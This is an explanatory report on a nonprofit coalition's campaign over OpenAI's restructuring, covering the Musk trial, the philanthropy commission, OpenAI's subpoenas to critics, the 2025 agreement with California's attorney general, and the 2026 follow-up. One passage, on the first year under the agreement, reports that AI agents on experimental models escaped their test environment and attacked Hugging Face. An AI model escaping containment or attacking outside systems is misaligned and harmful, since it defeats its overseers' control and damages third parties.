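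By 2026 Musk's aims conflicted outright with the coalition's. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the only remedy Musk had named in January was for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. The nonprofit's holdings were then worth about $130 billion, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares, so a Musk victory could have taken most of the assets the coalition wanted to protect. Shortly before the trial, Musk changed his demands and asked for Altman's removal as chief executive (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*), and OpenAI accused him of "sandbagging" it.

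The judge had sent the case to trial in January. She allowed Musk's claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its trust but rejected a claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The trial took place in Oakland that spring. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

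Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found the two main claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had been filed too late. Because they found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline, they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or consider its defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes William Savitt, the OpenAI lawyer who had co-signed the reply to the coalition's petition, as saying the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", which overstated the verdict.

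Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The coalition lost nothing legally, since it was not a party and the jury had not ruled on the question it cared about. It later cited evidence from the trial in its letters to Bonta.

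### The commission and the fund

On April 15, 2025, six days after the coalition filed its petition, OpenAI named the members of a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. Several were well known in the coalition's circles. Robert Ross had led the California Endowment, which had signed the petition, and Monica Lozano had run an education foundation. The others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*, were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the political and financial adviser Jack Oliver and, as convener, Daniel Zingale, who had worked for three California governors.

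The commission's timing looks like a response to the pressure. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) noted that OpenAI meant the commission partly as a signal that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". But the article describes the commission as already formed when OpenAI announced the names, so the idea may well have come before the petition, though perhaps not before the coalition's January letter. OpenAI said it wanted advice on how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". It could have wanted respectable allies too, but there is no public evidence that it created the commission to blunt the coalition's campaign.

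The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission held forums around California where community and civic leaders could raise concerns about AI and about OpenAI's giving. In July 2025, it delivered its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*. Its suggestions included a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would bring AI expertise to charities. The commissioners also urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety and accountability.

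The commission's members also wanted the nonprofit to stay in control, which OpenAI had already promised in May. Zingale told Newsday that AI was "too important to entrust to any one sector". They recommended a clearer separation between the charitable mission and commercial pressures, more transparency and a $50 million community fund. The coalition could have endorsed much of this. But the recommendations were not binding, and the commission disbanded after making them. OpenAI's board thanked the members in a statement and promised to keep listening and learning, but did not commit to any particular proposal.

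OpenAI did set up the fund, which it called the People-First AI Fund. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits across the United States, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants averaged about $195,000, and recipients could spend the money as they saw fit.

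One of the 208 grantees, PICO California, was a member of the coalition. PICO, a network of faith and community groups, was to receive $450,000. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the application was fairly light and the grant restricted advocacy no more than ordinary charity rules do. PICO planned to stay active in the coalition and keep pressing OpenAI to give more. This is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI was buying silence, but one grantee's experience does not show how the other 207 felt about criticizing a funder that might pay them again.

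Other members were unimpressed. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Catherine Bracy of TechEquity called the whole foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", and said it would be one whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Larger grants could answer Howard's objection but not Bracy's, because hers was about who controlled the money.

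The $40.5 million in grants was about 0.03 percent of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake. Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, which here would have been $6.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from that rule because it is legally a public charity. In its defense, nearly all of its wealth was in shares rather than cash, and the grants were more than five times the $7.5 million that OpenAI had given away in 2024.

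### The subpoenas

While the commission's report was still fresh, OpenAI began sending subpoenas to its critics. It did so through the Musk case, in which each side could demand documents from outsiders. By October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had disclosed that they had received one, as Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported for The Verge:

- the San Francisco Foundation
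- Encode
- The Midas Project
- Ekō
- the Future of Life Institute
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI also subpoenaed individuals, including Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin was a lead author of Not for Private Gain, so the subpoenas affected all three groups behind the August 4 open letter. A process server came looking for Johnston on August 19, fifteen days after the letter.

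OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding these groups, but it also asked The Midas Project to name all its donors, with dates and amounts, and to hand over its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said that, in practice, this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

OpenAI asked Encode for communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about AB 501, a bill that might have barred OpenAI's conversion. It asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, then requested everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. OpenAI asked about Zuckerberg because it believed Musk had tried to recruit him for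 the $97.4 billion bid. OpenAI acknowledged that Zuckerberg did not join the bid, according to TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs* (2025).

OpenAI gave a reasonable but incomplete explanation. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest, and subpoenas were a standard way to find out. Kwon later said that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, the other lawyer who had signed the reply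 to the coalition's petition, described the effort as exposing conflicts of interest.

That explains the questions about Musk's money much better than the rest. Who paid for Encode's brief might have mattered in the lawsuit, but it is hard to see why Encode's lobbying on SB 53 would. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the funding questions had little obvious relevance, given how speculative the links to Musk were. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The breadth of the requests supports Calvin's view, but it would also be consistent with litigators asking for everything they could think of. No internal document has come to light that shows which explanation is correct.

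The recipients mostly resisted. Encode told OpenAI it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund the group, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied. Johnston pointed out that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". Lawyers told Johnston he did not have to produce everything. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

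The court grew wary of OpenAI's requests too. A magistrate judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's bid, but in August 2025 the court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On August 29 the magistrate judge postponed further inquiries into the bid and any role Meta had played (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling did not settle whether the nonprofits had to comply with OpenAI's subpoenas, and no court appears to have decided that. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2, more than a month after the ruling.

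The San Francisco Foundation's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said its staff had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena to ask about the restructuring, and had told them then that the foundation had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI was entitled to doubt that and could have used a subpoena to check, but its request went well beyond Musk. Bell called it a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy. She also thought the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring, which Bonta was still reviewing.

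## The October 2025 agreement and the coalition's campaign since

Bonta never brought the lawsuit the coalition wanted. On October 27, 2025, his office and OpenAI signed the MOU, a six-page document in which the office promised not to object to the recapitalization if OpenAI met certain conditions (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware's attorney general accepted nearly the same terms the next day (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI then completed the deal. Its subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

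| What the petition demanded | What happened in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| A lawsuit and an injunction against the restructuring | Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions |
| A full accounting of the charitable assets | The MOU contains none |
| A valuation of at least $97.4 billion, with the right of control included | The MOU gives no figure but assumes the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit |
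| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | The nonprofit kept them, under the same board |

The coalition's formal demands were mostly about money and who should hold it, and it got little of what it asked for on either. Bonta mostly obtained terms about control of the company, though he did get one useful admission about the assets. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had declined to concede that a charitable trust existed. In the MOU, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California", but the parties did not list those assets.

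### Control of the company

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which is separate from its ordinary shares. As long as it holds that stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them and veto a sale or a change of mission. OpenAI's lawyers had described these powers in May. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

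Other shareholders have some power too. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by organizers of the April open letter, points out that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owns 26 percent of the ordinary shares and Microsoft 27 percent. If every share voted, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about nine tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. The nonprofit's position would be weaker if it sold its ordinary shares.

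The PBC's directors may weigh the mission against profit on most matters, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a director of the PBC.

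The MOU does not define "safety and security", and it bases the committee's powers partly on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of OpenAI's business the mission-only rule covers. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The MOU required OpenAI to have a second such director within a year. The other directors would serve on both boards, so they would be on both sides of any dispute between the charity and the company. The PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers give those directors mandatory annual training on their two sets of duties.

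Bonta's office also gained a permanent role. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives him time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change himself. The notice requirement does not cover selling shares to the public. It covers a sale of the nonprofit's 26 percent stake only if the sale would change who controls the PBC.

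### The conditions on Bonta's promise

Bonta promised not to object, provided that OpenAI had left out no material facts and that nothing in its business had changed enough to make the information it had given him out of date. His office stated that it was relying "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations, and it reserved all its rights.

These clauses give Bonta a reason to reopen the matter if he learns that OpenAI withheld something important. But they also show how much he depended on the party he was reviewing, including on whether the price was fair. The MOU does not specify what would happen if OpenAI had misled him. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge might well hesitate to undo a deal under which Microsoft, employees and other investors had already received their shares.

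### What the nonprofit received

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* valued the nonprofit's 26 percent stake at $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. When the coalition filed its petition, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. A 26 percent stake would then have been worth $78 billion, almost $20 billion below the petition's floor. The stake exceeded the floor only because OpenAI's valuation had risen. If the floor had risen in proportion, it would have reached about $162 billion.

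That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Musk's bid, which set the floor, was also meant to buy control, and the nonprofit kept considerable control in addition to its shares. The stake was also much larger than the one discussed earlier. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a figure of about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain calculated as 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. Nobody has publicly explained why the share grew.

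In return, the nonprofit gave up its old capped stake, which Reuters had reported in 2023 to be about 2 percent, and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. That right was worth nothing unless OpenAI became extremely profitable, in which case it might have been worth more than everything else combined. A warrant partly replaces it, giving the nonprofit an undisclosed number of additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Starting from a $500 billion valuation, and ignoring any new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion.

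OpenAI said the stake and the warrant together positioned the nonprofit to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Not for Private Gain replied that nobody could judge the exchange without knowing the warrant's terms and the old profit caps. It also worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public needed caution. The nonprofit's old claim to profits also rewarded growth, but unlike the warrant, it had no deadline.

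The nonprofit's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was "rights" to shares, presumably the warrant. By September 2026 the equity alone was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not for Private Gain (2026).

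Delaware hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. The MOU mentions Bonta's "advisors" without naming them. Neither state seems to have published a valuation, so the public can't check whether the price was fair.

The MOU also does not require the nonprofit to give the money away at any minimum pace. As a public charity, the nonprofit is exempt from the rule that private foundations distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year. OpenAI promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", roughly protection against the risks of AI, but gave no dates. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A private foundation with $200 billion in assets would have to distribute about $10 billion a year.

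### Reactions to the deal

The California Attorney General said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Delaware Senator Chris Coons was "thrilled", according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

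After the agreement, the San Francisco Foundation wrote that the coalition commended Bonta for listening to its concerns and committing to enforce directors' duties, but was still worried about the nonprofit's independence and how OpenAI had valued the assets. Judith Bell told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar said that the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee, and that nothing meaningful had changed.

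Aguilar was right about the board, but a lot had changed since the December 2024 plan. Not for Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" over that plan, but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission. It particularly regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. It also thanked the coalition by name.

Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told CalMatters that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. The committee's actual influence would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

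### The coalition's letters of 2026

The trial of Musk's lawsuit, which put internal OpenAI documents on the public record, gave the coalition its next chance to challenge the deal. On May 6, 2026, during the trial, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the nonprofit's board and OpenAI's compliance with the MOU adequately protected those assets.

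According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged governance plans by what they would personally gain, and that the trial record pointed to a lack of accounting for the charity's assets. It also questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Sam Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. This argument was well chosen, because an omission of material facts would release Bonta from his promise. But the coalition presented it as a suspicion, and the press release did not identify any fact that OpenAI had hidden.

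Later that month the coalition made a more specific complaint, about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing equipment from Cerebras Systems, a chip company whose investors included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, to make OpenAI produce documents and to find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office. The coalition relied on section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity must approve a deal in which its directors have a material financial interest.

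The conflict of interest looks real, at least for Altman and D'Angelo, who were directors of the nonprofit. The legal claim is less certain. Section 5233 covers transactions to which the charity itself is a party, and the buyer here was presumably the PBC or one of its companies. By the coalition's own later account, OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the MOU. It therefore had no signed contract to disclose to Bonta in October 2025, although it could have failed to tell him about negotiations or the directors' shares. A conflict can also be lawful if the other directors knew of it and approved a fair deal, which the documents might show.

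In July, after OpenAI filed its first paperwork for a public share sale, the coalition asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks in its governance. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned investors that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. They added that the SEC had proposed asking the most valuable companies for less disclosure, and that OpenAI might be worth as much as $1 trillion.

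The coalition was right about the Class N stock, and investors would want to know about it. But it was now telling the SEC that the nonprofit had a great deal of power over the company, after telling Bonta that the nonprofit was too weak to use that power. Both claims can be true if the board has strong legal rights but divided loyalties. In that case, the risk to investors is that the board might one day become independent and use those rights, as the coalition has always wanted.

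OpenAI does not seem to have answered any of these letters publicly, but its chair, Bret Taylor, testified at trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's safety committee can overrule the company.

Not for Private Gain wrote in September that OpenAI was reportedly planning the share sale for 2027 or sooner, and the sale does not appear to have taken place since. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers would survive the sale.

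### The first year under the MOU

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

A harder test came that summer, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. On June 27, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

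Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about those warnings. The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The MOU expressly lets it halt the release of a model, but OpenAI was still testing these models. The committee also oversees model development and can require safeguards, so it could probably have intervened if it had known enough. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the attack. The company also slowed its training for a time and called for stronger state safety rules.

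In September, Not for Private Gain reviewed the MOU clause by clause and judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three points: the mission-only rule, the resources that the PBC must give the nonprofit, and the independence of most of the PBC's directors. It found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. But much of the relevant information was not public, and the review did not establish that OpenAI was noncompliant.

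The same review criticized OpenAI for not yet appointing the second nonprofit-only director. On September 9, OpenAI gave that seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, almost seven weeks before the deadline. The nonprofit's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. The nine include two banking and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July and whose companies are OpenAI customers.

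In October the website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) graded OpenAI's first year under the deal. The coalition almost certainly wrote it, because the site refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own and quotes the coalition's complaint about board oversight from that letter. *OpenAI Report Card* said Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also listed Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, worth over $2 billion in all, and noted that a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general had taken up the subject.

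The facts about the board match the MOU, but some of the claims about safety are loose:

- The writers stated that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly. In fact it requires the PBC to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and does not mention staff for the committee.
- They wrote that OpenAI had dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission. Under the MOU, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate had to stay as it was, and Not for Private Gain found no change to it. OpenAI may have reworded a description of the mission elsewhere.
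- Their headline was that OpenAI had dismantled safety teams "since" the restructuring. Further down, they spread the four closures over roughly two years, though the restructuring was only a year old.

None of these errors affects the main complaint that nine directors still have duties to both the charity and its investors. The MOU required only one more independent seat, so Christiano's appointment satisfied it without changing those directors' duties.

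### The November 2026 lawsuit

In mid-November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, naming the nonprofit among the defendants. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, said that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case is about the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta called "entirely foreseeable".

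The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It cites California's unfair competition law, which the state uses to protect consumers, and a public nuisance statute. Its caption does not list charitable trust law among the grounds, and the suit is not the one the coalition asked for in 2025. The MOU did not block the suit, because both sides had reserved their rights in any other litigation.

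Naming the nonprofit in the case could hurt the coalition's cause, because any civil penalties the nonprofit had to pay could come out of the assets the coalition wants to protect. But the case may also reveal what the safety committee knew, which the coalition could use in its argument about the board.

It is unclear whether Bonta is also investigating the charitable assets. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that his office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" of OpenAI in response to a public records request, but they did not give its subject. Their article appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt the investigation. It could concern the charity or another matter, such as the safety of teenagers who use ChatGPT. Bonta's office has not announced an inquiry into the nonprofit's assets since it signed the MOU.
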